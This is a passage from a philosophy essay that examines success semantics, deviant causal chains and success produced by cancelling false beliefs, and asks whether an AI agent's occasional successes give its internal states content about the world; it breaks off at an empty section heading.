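# Lucky and Deviant Success: Can an AI Agent's Occasional Successes Give Its States Content About the World?

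## How success could fix what a belief is about

Success semantics is a theory of what gives a belief its content, meaning what makes it about water rather than wine, or about anything at all. According to the theory, a belief is true under the same conditions in which actions based on it succeed. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927, and J. T. Whyte turned it into a general theory in 1990.

A weak spot in the theory is that people sometimes get what they want by luck, or by a route they never planned, and such a success seems to reveal little about what they believed. The same doubt arises for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools and services or addressing people. An agent may get a parcel delivered on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday. Does the occasional success give its internal states worldly content, meaning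 content about things and events outside the computer and not only text, files or signals? That depends on how success contributes to content in general, so this section begins with people and animals, for whom the theory was made.

### What a theory of content has to explain

In *Success semantics*, the philosopher Nanay (2012) uses a thought about a papaya to introduce the task of a theory of content, which is to explain how the thought relates to the fruit. A stone lying beside the papaya, by contrast, isn't about anything. A naturalistic theory has to explain the thought's relation to the fruit without presupposing meaning or aboutness, so it can appeal to little besides causes, dispositions and behaviour.

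It is hard to explain what fixes a belief's content because beliefs can be false. A theory of content must give each belief a truth condition (how the world must be for the belief to be true) that the world can fail to meet. For example, someone can believe that the fruit on the table is a papaya when it is a mango, and the belief is still about papayas. If a state were about whatever causes it, the papaya-thought would be about papayas or badly lit mangoes, since both can cause it, and it would be true of both. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

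One response is to start from what a belief leads to instead of what produced it, as success semantics does. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, complain that most theories of representation focus almost entirely on how representations come about and neglect how a creature uses them.

### Ramsey's chicken

A chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar and now avoids it. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful to the chicken if they are poisonous, but if they are harmless, it has missed a meal. Ramsey proposed, in a passage that Nanay quotes, that "any set of actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" might count as a belief that p, and that the belief is true if the actions are useful. The chicken's avoidance is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so on Ramsey's proposal it counts as a belief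 that they are poisonous, even if the chicken has no words or inner picture for this.

Ramsey distinguished a mental factor in belief from an objective one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), the mental factor in the chicken's case is the bird's behaviour of refraining, and the objective factor consists of the caterpillar and the property of being poisonous. Usefulness connects the two and so determines which belief the chicken has, but whether that belief is true depends on the caterpillars. On Ramsey's view, saying it is true that Caesar was murdered is only a longer way of saying that he was murdered.

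He also limited the proposal to simple cases and set aside beliefs that people put into words and consciously assert. Nanay stresses this restriction.

### Whyte's two principles

Whyte dropped the restriction and brought in desire, because a person, unlike Ramsey's chicken, may act very differently on the same belief depending on what she wants. He identified the truth condition of a belief with "that which guarantees" success whatever the person wants, so that she gets it by doing what her desire and the belief together lead her to do. Dokic and Engel call this Ramsey's principle, and the name is still used. Success here means fulfilling the desire the agent acted on, whether or not the result was good for her.

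Whyte (1991), quoted in Chandler's *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (2006), states a matching principle for desires: a desire is fulfilled by whatever is guaranteed to result from any action it causes, if the beliefs that helped to cause the action are true.

*Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) illustrates Ramsey's principle with a flask. I am thirsty, believe that there is water in the flask, and drink from it. This quenches my thirst if there is water in the flask, but most likely not if it is empty. My success therefore seems to depend on the presence of water, and the principle makes that the truth condition of my belief.

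But this single drink does not show that the belief is about water. Cold tea or lemonade would have quenched the thirst just as well, so the belief could equally be that the flask holds something drinkable. Only other desires can distinguish these candidates. Someone who believed there was water in the flask and wanted to rinse a cut would pour it over the cut, and lemonade would do that job badly. Someone who wanted to top up a car battery would damage it with tea. The action and its result change with the desire, while the water stays constant. Dokic and Engel make the same point in general terms when they identify the truth condition with the invariant condition in the world that guarantees success whatever the goal, rather than with the result of any one action.

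Most of these actions never take place. The owner of the flask drinks once and goes home. So the principle has to cover the actions a belief would cause in combination with desires the person may never have, as well as those it does cause. This also helps pragmatists answer the long-standing objection that some false beliefs are useful. Dokic and Engel reply that usefulness on an actual occasion was never the test. A belief that helps its owner once might still mislead them in many other actions.

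In symbols, let A(B, D) be the action that belief B and desire D would together cause. Then, leaving other beliefs aside for the moment:

- B's truth condition is the condition p such that, for every desire D, if p holds, A(B, D) fulfils D.
- D's fulfilment condition is the outcome o such that, for every belief B, if B is true, A(B, D) brings about o.

Both principles need some care. If water being in the flask guarantees success, so does water being in the flask on a Tuesday, but the belief that there is water in the flask isn't about Tuesdays. So "that which guarantees" success has to mean the weakest condition that guarantees it, which brings back the "only if" in Ramsey's remark about the chicken. Chandler notes in passing that the principle for desires has a similar problem, because true beliefs may guarantee much more than the agent cares about. For example, drinking water always adds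 a little to the drinker's weight, but that isn't what a thirsty person wants.

The drinker also has collateral beliefs, which are other beliefs that help to produce the same action. She believes, for example, that the flask is in her rucksack and that the cap unscrews to the left. If one of these is false, she may stay thirsty with plenty of water in the flask. The standard answer to this problem, which Nanay sets out, resembles solving simultaneous equations. The belief about water combines with one set of collateral beliefs to produce the drink, with another to produce the rinsing of the cut, and with a third to produce some other action. If the belief about water and the collateral beliefs are all true, the action is guaranteed to succeed. The belief about water contributes its own truth condition every time.

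Beliefs that fall short of certainty raise a further complication. Tang (2014), in *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, imagines Ida, who believes to degree 0.5 that p. She accepts a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs nothing otherwise. Her action fulfils her desire for money if p is false, so the principle, applied directly, wrongly implies that the content of her partial belief is not-p. Defenders reply that the content is whatever would guarantee success if she were fully convinced. Dokic and Engel add that a belief must have a content before it can have a degree. Tang finds the reply unsatisfactory, and it does make the content of Ida's belief depend on what she would do if she were fully convinced, which she is not.

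### The circle

Ramsey's principle uses the fulfilment of desires to explain what a belief is about, while the principle for desires uses the truth of beliefs to explain what fulfils a desire. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, counts this apparent circle among the theory's significant outstanding problems, since a naturalistic theory has to explain the content of both beliefs and desires.

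Mutual dependence is not necessarily a problem, because two kinds of state can be defined together by the roles they play in a system, as long as something constrains the system. But these two principles constrain it very little. Suppose someone raising a flask to her lips believes that it holds water and wants a mouthful of water. If the belief is true, her action gives her the water, and both principles hold. Now suppose instead that she believes the flask holds sand and wants a mouthful of sand. If that belief were true, the same movement would give her the sand, and both principles would hold again. Extending the swap to everything else she does would take some ingenuity, but the two principles alone do not rule it out.

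Whyte saw the difficulty and proposed fixing the contents of a few desires by other means, using the fact that getting what one wants ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. Those desires would fix the contents of the beliefs that combine with them, the beliefs would fix the contents of further desires, and so on.

Chandler argues that this cannot work as described. Ramsey's principle concerns the fulfilment of *any* desire with which a belief could combine, so nobody can apply it knowing only a few of them. If the belief combines with no other desires, the next stage has nothing to explain, and if it does combine with others, its truth condition was not yet settled when Whyte wanted to use it. The flask example supports Chandler, because water and lemonade would both satisfy thirst, so thirst alone cannot settle which of them the belief is about. A defender might answer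 that a few known desires narrow the possible truth conditions and that later rounds narrow them further. That seems reasonable, but it replaces a definition with a method of approximation, and somebody would have to show that the approximations converge. Dokic and Engel go further than Chandler and deny that an independent account of desires is possible.

### Where truth and success come apart

Ramsey's "if, and only if" makes two claims about the chicken, and in human life both of them fail.

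The first failure occurs when an agent succeeds by acting on a false belief. Suppose a flask holds cold tea, but its owner believes it holds water. She drinks from it to quench her thirst, and it works. This is lucky success, which means success that does not depend on the truth of the beliefs behind the action, or depends on it only by coincidence. It casts doubt on inferring what an agent had in mind from the fact that her action worked. A related doubt arises even when all her beliefs are true, because her reasons can lead to the outcome she wanted through a deviant causal chain, a route of the wrong kind for her to have brought about the outcome intentionally.

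The second is true belief without success. In an example from González de Prado Salas, I correctly believe that I poured water into my flask, but I stay thirsty because the flask has a hole I don't know about. I need not have any false beliefs for the action to fail, because my ignorance of the hole is enough. The example challenges the word "guarantees" in Ramsey's principle, and Whyte tried to answer it by attributing a further belief to the agent, that nothing will prevent the action from succeeding.

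The two failures need different repairs, and a repair for one may not help with the other. If an agent succeeds only occasionally, its successes may be poor evidence of what it represents, as in the tea case. Its many failures may also be poor evidence that it represents nothing, as in the hole case.

### Beliefs and goals in an AI agent

Ramsey wrote about chickens and people, and Whyte's principles concern creatures with beliefs and desires. Applying the principles to an AI agent extends their work and needs its own defence.

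Consider an agent that has to get a parcel to an office by Friday. It queries a directory, finds that the office is listed as open until six, and places an order with a courier. Several things in the agent might play the part of a belief. One is the line about opening hours in the running text from which the language model produces its next step. Another is the pattern of numerical activity inside the network while it processes that line. The user's instruction might play the part of a desire, as might whatever disposition training has left in the model to keep working until certain results come back. These candidates for belief and desire combine to produce behaviour, as Whyte's principles require.

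Whether that amounts to having beliefs and desires is disputed. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Sceptics answer that a program for continuing text can produce the same outputs without believing or wanting anything, and that talk of its beliefs is a convenient shorthand. Without settling this dispute, we can still ask what content the states would have if they played the roles of beliefs and desires.

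Even then the account is circular, because the condition that guarantees success depends on the content of the agent's goal. If the goal is for the parcel to arrive, that condition includes the office being open, which is a fact about a building. If the goal is only to receive a message confirming delivery, the condition may be a fact about the courier's server, and then the state has no content about the world. The user's instruction does not settle which goal the agent has, because the instruction gets its content from the user and the language she wrote it in, and the goal that drives the agent may not match it.

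Success semantics is one theory of content among several. Informational theories, in Dokic and Engel's summary, define a representation's content by the information it carries, usually through causal laws that connect it with what it represents. Teleological theories appeal to biological functions, or to the conditions under which a mechanism did what natural selection favoured it for. Shojaeenejad also discusses conceptual role semantics, on which a state's content depends on its relations to the thinker's other states, and combines it with success semantics in a two-part theory. On an informational theory, the agent's line about opening hours might be about the office because of how the directory entry came to be there, even if no parcel ever arrived. So even if success semantics is false, or gives an AI agent's states no content about the world, those states might still have such content.

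## Davidson's climber: an outcome caused in the wrong way

In Whyte's statement of Ramsey's principle, a belief and a desire together *cause* an action. Donald Davidson had already based a theory of action on causation in 1963. Ten years later he described a climber whose belief and desire cause exactly the outcome he wants, although he does not bring it about intentionally. This case is a problem for Davidson's theory and, with a small change, for Ramsey's principle as well.

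### Reasons as causes

Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses Davidson's example of a man who flips a switch to turn on the light and thereby alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. One movement of his hand did both things, but only turning on the light was intentional. It was intentional because he wanted light and believed that flipping the switch would produce it. Davidson used the term "primary reason" for a want, in a very broad sense, paired with a belief about what would satisfy it.

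The primary reason also has to cause the action. Someone who has promised to collect her daughter at ten leaves a dull party at that time. Her boredom and her promise each make it reasonable to leave, but she may have left only because of the promise. Davidson thought a theory of action must explain this "because", and that nobody had a good alternative to treating it as causal.

In 1963 Davidson claimed only that a primary reason is necessary for acting intentionally. His climber example shows why he did not call it sufficient. A climber is holding a companion on a rope. He would like to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken, and the companion falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his hold, and they caused it to loosen, but he never chose to let go and did not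 do it intentionally. His reasons led to the outcome through a deviant causal chain.

### Before the movement and after it

Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* discusses two other cases alongside the climber. In Daniel Bennett's case, an inexperienced gunman tries to shoot a man and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild boars, which trample the man to death. In Roderick Chisholm's case, a nephew who wants to kill his uncle drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In the usual telling, he drives recklessly because the thought of the murder has agitated him.

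The gunman intentionally aimed and pulled the trigger, but the climber did nothing intentionally, because losing one's grip from nerves is not intentional under any description. The climber's case is an example of basic deviance, in which the causal chain goes wrong between the agent's mental states and his first movement. The boar case is an example of consequential deviance, since the chain goes wrong later, between the movement and the outcome.

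A case can belong with the boars even if everything odd in it happens inside the agent's body, as long as it happens after he has acted. Keil cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a useless drug. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. Keil puts the nephew with the boars too, because he was clearly acting at the time, although the oddity in his case is mostly that he didn't know who was in front of the car.

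### Plans, sensitivity, control and proportion

In the boar case, the killing did not go according to plan. Jerome Shaffer proposed in 1968 that whoever needs a means to reach an end must also bring about the means intentionally. The gunman's means was a bullet, and the nephew had presumably not planned to meet his uncle by chance. But the proposal does not help with the climber, because he had no plan for how his fingers would open and so they could not depart from one.

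It also has trouble with ordinary successes, because hardly anything happens exactly as planned. A striker shoots at goal and the goalkeeper's fingertips deflect the ball a little, but it still goes in. He scored intentionally, so somebody defending the view would have to say how much deflection is too much. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that adding detail to the plan only invites new cases. Suppose the gunman plans to kill the man by hitting him in the chest. The bullet hits the chest but a bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact knocks the man onto a knife. Or suppose the bullet follows the planned path to the centimetre, but only because an invisible superhero took hold of it halfway and steered it. Ward (2023), in *Extending credit*, has a simpler case of the same kind, in which one gust of wind blows a shot off course and another blows it back on target. It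 is hard to exclude the superhero case by adding to the plan. If the gunman plans that nobody will interfere, he is planning to be in control, and then the requirement of control is what excludes the case.

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop asked instead whether the behaviour is sensitive to the content of the intention. An archer who had meant to hit the left-hand target would have turned to the left. But the climber's hands would have slackened in the same way even if he had intended to let go with one hand first, so the movement wasn't sensitive to his intention. This test handles ordinary nervousness well. Peacocke described a harder case, in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from his brain and stimulates his nerves accordingly. The patient's movement matches every detail of what he intends, yet it seems to be at least partly the neurophysiologist's doing.

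In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Schlosser defends a related repair for basic deviance, on which the mental state must cause the movement in virtue of its content. The climber's thought of letting go fails this condition because it loosens his grip through nervousness, which doesn't have the right kind of content. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that when he kicks a ball, many of his leg movements aren't responses to the content of his wish to kick it either. Schlosser answers that those movements are parts of the kick, not causes of it, and that only the kick as a whole has to respond to the intention. That seems right, but the case of the boars needs a different repair.

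Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1978 that people act when their movements are under their guidance. In his example, a driver is coasting downhill and does nothing because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to brake or steer if he needs to. Di Nucci thinks the deviant cases are convincing because the agents in them lack control. The climber has lost control of his hands, and the agent in the boar case does not control the herd.

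For the climber this is hard to dispute. It is less clear for the boars, because even an expert marksman can't steer a bullet after it has left the barrel, a point Keil makes against a similar proposal by John Searle. Control over distant results must therefore involve something besides readiness to intervene, perhaps skill, which Di Nucci does not fully work out. Appealing to control also threatens to make a causal theory of action circular. Bishop insisted that such a theory may not use an unexplained notion of control, since exercising control is already a way of acting. Joshua Shepherd does explain control in causal terms. But on his account, as Asma (2023) summarises it in *From causation to conscious control*, an agent controls a movement if and only if the relevant psychological states cause it in the right way, and "in the right way" is the phrase that needed explaining. Di Nucci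 accepts that control is necessary and gives up the causal theory.

McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, looks for the fault in the causation itself. He borrows Stephen Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things. She pecks at a scarlet triangle. Saying that the scarlet caused her to peck is misleading, since crimson would have worked too. The redness is the proportional cause, because it includes what the effect required and nothing more. McDonnell thinks that ropes and grips had little to do with what unnerved the climber, and that any thought of deliberately harming someone for his own benefit would have had the same effect. The proportional cause is that more general thought, which does not match the loosening of a rope closely enough to make the loosening intentional.

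McDonnell does not discuss the boars, but the idea could extend to them, because a shot at a tin can would have startled them as well. But ordinary causal claims are disproportionate too. People say that hemlock killed Socrates, though many other poisons would have killed him. McDonnell leaves open whether disproportionate causal claims are false or only misleading, and recommends that causal theorists add proportionality as a requirement of their own.

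### Davidson's doubt

Davidson expected no repair to succeed. He wrote that a reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of saying what the right way is. A complete list of the conditions would give a strict law that an intentional action of a certain type always occurs when they hold. Davidson believed that no strict laws connect minds with behaviour. What a person believes and wants depends on everything else she believes and wants, and too many things can intervene between her reasons and the result for anyone to list them all.

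Keil defends this doubt and argues that plans have gaps, as fiction does. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it. Similarly, the gunman did not consider the boars, so strictly speaking the stampede contradicts nothing in his plan. He can say only afterwards that he didn't mean to do it like that. According to Keil, a deviant chain departs from the course of events that would have matched the intention as the agent specifies it in hindsight.

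An agent could abuse this privilege, so Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted in the same way had he known of the complication. The striker would still have shot, but it is less clear what the gunman would have done. A ruthless gunman might have fired even more readily had he known about the boars, yet the actual killing would still be a fluke. Keil would reply that a gunman who knew about the boars would have a different plan, one that included them, but then the test no longer settles the original case.

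Tännsjö argues in *On deviant causal chains* (2009) that there is no need for a general criterion. He holds that each type of act has its own standard for the causal chain, so that letting go of a rope requires control of the hands, while kicking a ball does not require control of every movement of the leg. Schlosser complains that Tännsjö never says what the different standards are. The complaint is fair, though people do sort actions into intentional and unintentional without being able to state a criterion.

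### How people judge lucky outcomes

Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, hypothesizes that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that they think the agent's desire caused it. They regard a cause as strong if the outcome would not have happened without it, and if it would still have led to the outcome under slightly different circumstances. When a poor marksman hits the bull's-eye by luck, his desire to hit it fails the second condition, because a small change in the wind would have made him miss.

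In the first of three experiments, 198 people in the United States read four stories about a man firing a rifle. He was an expert or a bad shot, and he either hit a bull's-eye or killed his aunt. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether he had done it intentionally and whether it had happened because he wanted it to. The mean intention ratings were 6.65 for the expert and 5.19 for the bad shot, and the mean causal ratings were 6.56 and 5.35. Skill made less difference to both ratings when he killed his aunt.

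The second experiment, with 673 people, asked about ends and means separately. In one story, Joan wants to kill Bill, who is on path eight, and pulls a lever that sends an arrow down one of ten paths at random. The arrow kills him. People agreed that she killed Bill intentionally (6.01) but not that she intentionally sent the arrow down path eight (2.62), although it had to take that path to kill him. Their causal ratings differed in the same direction (5.39 and 2.68). The results supported the hypothesis less well for a harmless story in which a game show contestant wins a car by drawing a green ball. People rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the green ball (2.70 against 2.20), but the causal ratings were nearly equal.

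In the third experiment, 142 participants judged girls who wanted a green gumball and got one from a machine with two buttons. The girl either knew what the buttons did or pressed one at random, and the machine either worked or drew from the wrong container, which held mostly purple gumballs. The mean rating for intention was 4.65 when the machine worked and 3.14 when it malfunctioned, although nothing in the girl's mind was different. The malfunction lowered this rating more when she knew what the buttons did, as Quillien had predicted, and causal ratings followed the same pattern.

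Across the twelve conditions of the three experiments, average ratings of causation and intention correlated at 0.98. That figure overstates how closely individuals' two judgements are correlated, because averaging removes most of the noise, and the same people gave both ratings. Quillien describes the evidence as mostly correlational and estimates that causal judgements account for only about half of the effect of luck. But causal ratings predicted intention ratings better than did ratings of know-how or of whether the action had made the outcome more likely.

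None of the experiments tested a climber. Quillien discusses a marksman so eager to hit the target that his finger twitches on the trigger, and suggests that people refuse to call the hit intentional because desires do not normally produce results that way. So a strong causal link from desire to outcome isn't enough to make the outcome intentional. A climber's nerves might make him drop his companion every time he was tempted to, without his ever doing it on purpose.

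### Nerves and Ramsey's principle

These works ask whether someone acted intentionally. The argument below goes beyond their claims by using deviant chains against a theory of content, which none of them does. Keil comes closest, in a footnote that includes John Perry's remark that actions caused by beliefs and desires will often promote the satisfaction of the desires if the beliefs are true. Perry's "often" is weaker than Whyte's "guarantees".

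Davidson's own climber is not a counterexample to the principle. He believes that loosening his hold would rid him of the weight. When his nerves loosen it, his desire is fulfilled if and only if loosening it rids him of the weight, which is the correct truth condition for his belief. His nerves happened to produce the same movement as a deliberate decision would have, so the cause of the movement makes no difference to the belief's content.

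But imagine another climber with the same belief, who wants to keep his companion safe. He is so unnerved by the thought of how easily he could drop him that his hands slacken, and the companion falls. His belief was true, and together with his desire it caused the movement, but the desire was not fulfilled. A different truth condition would not help, because no condition could make the same slackening both drop the companion, as the murderous climber wants, and not drop him, as the loyal climber wants. Since the principle covers every desire with which a belief could combine, it leaves the belief with no truth condition that could ever hold.

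Nerves can also lead to success, so a defender can't deal with them just by calling the loyal climber's nerves an obstacle, like the hole in the flask, and relying on Whyte's extra belief that nothing stands in the way. Suppose a bedridden patient believes that everyone has gone home and left him alone, and this belief makes his hands tremble whenever he wants something. In fact, a nurse who knows his habits is often watching through a glass door. When she sees the trembling, she works out what he wants, such as water or a blanket, and brings it. The trembling fulfils any desire he is likely to have in bed if the nurse is watching, and otherwise it doesn't. Ramsey's principle therefore implies that he believes a nurse who knows his habits is watching, when he actually believes that nobody is there.

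The case depends on a helper who serves every desire. The boars are much less of a problem, because they only help someone who wants that particular man dead. A stampede would not help a gunman who had the same beliefs about his aim but wanted to hit a tin can, so varying the desire eliminates the boars from the truth condition, just as it eliminated lemonade from the belief about the flask. Varying the desire does not eliminate the nurse, and it would not eliminate Di Nucci's superhero if the superhero steered every bullet to wherever the gunman wanted it. So the distinction between basic and consequential deviance matters less for content than it does for action. Content depends more on whether the same outside condition makes the behaviour succeed across many different desires.

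An AI agent can be in the patient's position. Suppose an agent handles orders through a company's messaging service, and one of its internal states makes its messages far too long, whatever the task. The service forwards overlong messages to a clerk, who looks up the customer's account and arranges what the customer needs. The state's effects fulfil the agent's goal if and only if a clerk is on duty, so by Ramsey's principle the state is a belief that a clerk is on duty. The state would then have content about the world because of a fault in the agent's writing.

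### Whether the principle can exclude nerves

The natural reply, that the principle covers only actions and trembling isn't one, presupposes the contents that the principle was supposed to supply. On Davidson's account, a movement is an action only if it is intentional under some description, which requires a reason whose content fits it. So we must already know the contents of an agent's beliefs and desires to decide which movements are actions. Appealing to intentions has the same problem, since an intention is always an intention to do something in particular and so has content of its own. Schlosser's "in virtue of content" and Keil's specification in hindsight don't help either. This is no criticism of Schlosser or Keil, who were explaining action and could take content for granted.

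Beliefs and desires defined together already had too few constraints. A defender could accept the circle and define actions together with them too, but that would leave even fewer. On the perverse interpretation of the hiker, she believes her flask contains sand and wants sand. If she does something that doesn't fit, such as rinsing a cut with the contents, the interpretation's advocate can now dismiss the movement as a nervous slip rather than an action.

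A naturalistic success semantics is meant to build content out of things without content, so it has to explain "in the right way". Davidson left the phrase unexplained, but he did not have that aim. Tännsjö's position is also harder to hold here, because separate standards for each type of act are useful only to somebody who knows which type of act they are judging, and often nobody knows this about an unfamiliar creature or machine.

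The principle needs a repair that can be stated without mentioning content. Sensitivity does not exclude the trembling if it requires only that different internal states lead to systematically different behaviour, because the patient may tremble more violently the more alone he feels. It would have to require that the behaviour differs in a way that *corresponds* to what the states are about, and that mentions content. Proportionality can be stated without mentioning content, and it does exclude the trembling, since many other frightening thoughts would have caused it. But it also excludes ordinary actions. The hiker who believed there was water in her flask would also have drunk from it if she had believed it held lemonade, so her belief about water is not the proportional cause of her drinking.

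Guidance looks more promising. Frankfurt describes it in terms of readiness to make adjustments that compensate for interference, and we can observe whether something makes such adjustments even if we don't know what it believes. If someone steadied the patient's hands, he would do nothing to get them trembling again, whereas the hiker would reach for her flask in its new place if someone moved it. A success semanticist could therefore count only guided behaviour among the effects that fix a belief's truth condition, which would exclude the patient and both climbers. The same test works on the imagined AI agent. If its developers cut its messages to the permitted length, it does nothing to lengthen them, but if a courier rejects an order because the postcode is wrong, it may look up the right one and try again.

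This repair raises a problem, because not everything that compensates for interference belongs to the agent. Frankfurt distinguishes movements that a person guides from movements guided by some other mechanism, as when the pupils adjust to light. The distinction is easy to apply to humans, at least roughly. But an AI agent works through other programs that make their own corrections. If the courier's software had corrected the postcode, the parcel would still have arrived. To apply the repair, we would have to say which of these corrections are the agent's before knowing which of its states are beliefs.

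## The traveller with the fast watch: success from false beliefs

A woman believes that the train to London leaves at 5 o'clock. It leaves at 4, but her watch is an hour fast, so she catches it. Unlike Davidson's climber, whose nervousness made him loosen his grip, she acts in an ordinary way, looking at her watch, walking to the station and getting on. González de Prado Salas mentions the case in a footnote to show that a person's action can succeed even if her beliefs are false.

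### Two errors that cancel

Suppose the walk to the station takes her twenty minutes and she likes to be ten minutes early. She sets off when her watch shows 4:30, which is really 3:30, and reaches the platform at 3:50. When the train pulls out at 4, her watch shows 5, so nothing she sees reveals either mistake.

Either mistake alone would have changed when she arrived. With a correct watch, she would have arrived at 4:50, fifty minutes after the train had gone. If she had known the right departure time but still used the fast watch, she would have arrived at 2:50 and waited seventy minutes. Let *e* be how many minutes too late she thinks the train leaves, *w* how many minutes fast her watch is, and *m* the margin she allows in minutes. Then she arrives *m* + *w* − *e* minutes before the train leaves. With *m* = 10 and *e* = *w* = 60, she arrives ten minutes early, as planned, and she would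 also do so if both errors were three hours.

This is consistent with the claim that true beliefs guarantee success, since the traveller would also have caught the train if both her beliefs had been true. But on Ramsey's principle, the joint truth condition of her beliefs is the weakest condition that guarantees success. If we go by this journey alone, that condition is roughly that the train will not leave before her watch shows 5. It was met, so the principle implies that she made no mistake. The theory does not yet have a way to count a false belief as false when it leads to success.

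One could reply that she did act on true beliefs. Mellor and Bradley (2020), in *Conditionals*, claim that an action succeeds if and only if the agent's beliefs are true, and by beliefs they mean a pair of conditionals. Someone who pays extra to fly first class believes that if he pays he will fly first class, and that if he doesn't pay he won't. On their account, a conditional is true if and only if, in the circumstances, the disposition to infer its second part from its first would not lead from a true belief to a false one. The traveller believes that if she sets off now she will catch the train, and that if she stays at home she will miss it. Both conditionals are true on this account because the circumstances include her watch, so she is not a counterexample to Mellor and Bradley's claim.

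But success semantics is also supposed to explain the content of her belief about the timetable, and the truth of the conditionals doesn't change that belief. It is also doubtful that every action depends on a conditional of this kind. Wrenn, in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, cites growing evidence that perceptual and background beliefs often guide action directly, without people first inferring a belief about means and ends. The traveller, for example, may have glanced at her watch and stood up without making any such inference.

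### Changing the action

Whyte in 1997, and Dokic and Engel in their book on Ramsey, gave a different answer, which González de Prado Salas reports in the same footnote. They accept that a false belief can lead to a successful action, but claim that *all* the actions that could follow from a belief will succeed only if the belief is true. González de Prado Salas does not discuss this answer further, because his own objection concerns true beliefs that lead to failure. He does not connect it with deviant causal chains, and neither do Dokic and Engel in their later chapter.

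That chapter contains the stronger claim that the success of an agent's action implies that his beliefs are true. The traveller is a counterexample if the claim applies to single actions. Dokic and Engel could say that she did not catch the train intentionally, since they also hold that an action is intentional only if the beliefs behind it are well grounded. But hers may have been well grounded, since she may have read a misprinted timetable and trusted a watch that had always been reliable. A more charitable reading is that the claim is about all the actions that an agent's beliefs could lead to.

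Read this way, it gives the right result for the traveller. Suppose she wants a friend to catch the same train and tells him to be at the station by 5. His watch is correct, so he finds an empty platform. Her false belief about the timetable led to this action too, but her fast watch didn't affect when he arrived, so nothing cancelled the mistake.

Even the friend doesn't pin down the hour, because he would also have caught a train that left at 6. If catching trains were the only thing anybody did with the belief, its truth condition would be that the train leaves at 5 or later. But the traveller could also ask him to film the train as it pulls out at 5, and he would fail if it left at any other time. Other actions test her watch without involving the timetable. She might switch on the radio for the six o'clock news, an hour too soon, and get the middle of a play. Leaving aside the endless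 background conditions, such as the train's having a driver, these actions succeed under the following conditions:

- She catches the train herself if *e* − *w* is no greater than *m*.
- Her friend films the departure if *e* = 0.
- She hears the news if *w* = 0.

Her journey can succeed despite errors of any size, as long as they match, but the film and the news leave no room for error. The repair would fail if someone rescued every action, as the bedridden patient's nurse did. But two mistaken beliefs seldom rescue every action, so the repair seems good for ordinary cases of compensating errors.

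### Errors that never come apart

The repaired theory implies that a belief is true if it would serve every possible purpose as well as a true one would, which may be harder to accept.

Suppose the traveller gets both the time and the timetable from her phone, which she has set to the wrong time zone. The phone adds an hour to its clock and to every departure time, so *e* and *w* are always equal. She lives alone, makes no appointments and never misses a train, so her actual record contains no failures. But the friend with the correct watch would miss his train if she invited him. Under the repair, that possible failure is enough to show an error.

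If everyone she could possibly talk to had the same kind of phone, and the station clock and the radio were also an hour forward, no possible action would go wrong, and it seems that nobody would be mistaken. People in Bristol once kept a time about ten minutes behind London's, and they weren't wrong about when it was noon. In the same way, "5 o'clock" would be these people's name for the hour that others call 4.

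One might hesitate to generalise from clocks, because the same reasoning is much less comfortable in other cases. Imagine villagers who believe that spirits live in the marsh and cause fever. They keep away from the marsh after dark and catch less malaria. If they also leave out food to calm the spirits, the fever comes anyway, and the repair correctly implies that they are mistaken. But suppose that avoiding the marsh is the only thing they would ever do about spirits. Then their success requires only that something in the marsh causes fever, which is true. A success semanticist would have to interpret their word for spirits as a word for whatever carries the fever. That interpretation seems wrong if the villagers also describe the spirits' faces. The success semanticist can answer that describing is an action too, but it is hard to name a desire that describing a face would fulfil if and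 only if the face exists.

In terms of Nanay's comparison with simultaneous equations, the problem is that equations containing only the difference *e* − *w* cannot determine either error, however many there are, because adding the same amount to both leaves the difference unchanged. At least one action must depend on the belief about the timetable and not on the watch.

To find such an action, the success semanticist has to vary one belief while holding the other fixed. She has to identify the fixed belief without using its content, *that the train leaves at 5*, because content is what she is trying to explain. She could identify it, for instance, as the trace that reading the timetable left in the traveller's memory. She can then correct the watch and leave the memory alone, and the traveller arrives at 4:50, after the train has gone. No step in this procedure mentions content, and she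 is entitled to treat the two states separately because each can change physically without the other.

In practice people's beliefs are less separate than this. If somebody told the traveller that her watch was fast, she might doubt the timetable too, and the test would have changed both beliefs. With some creatures the test is impossible. A bird that visits a feeder whenever it fills may remember the hour only as a phase of its own internal clock. If the clock runs ahead, the memory is off by the same amount, and nobody can replace the clock to test the memory separately. It would be arbitrary to credit the bird with two matching errors instead of one true belief about when the food comes.

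Whyte and his critics wrote about people, but the test is easier to carry out on an AI agent, at least if its beliefs are lines in the text it works from. Suppose an agent has to get a parcel to an office before it closes. One line gives the closing time as 17:00 and another gives the present time as 14:30. Both come from a server that runs an hour ahead, so the office actually closes at 16:00 and the time is actually 13:30. The agent correctly works out that it has two and a half hours, and it orders a two-hour courier, who arrives at 15:30. Its engineers can copy the agent, correct only the line with the present time and run the copy. The copy works out that it has three and a half hours and picks a cheaper courier who takes three, so he arrives at 16:30, after the office has closed.

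The engineers can identify the lines by their position in the text, without deciding what the lines are about. This would be harder if the agent's beliefs were patterns of activity in its network, because changing one pattern could alter many others.

### Whether truth explains success

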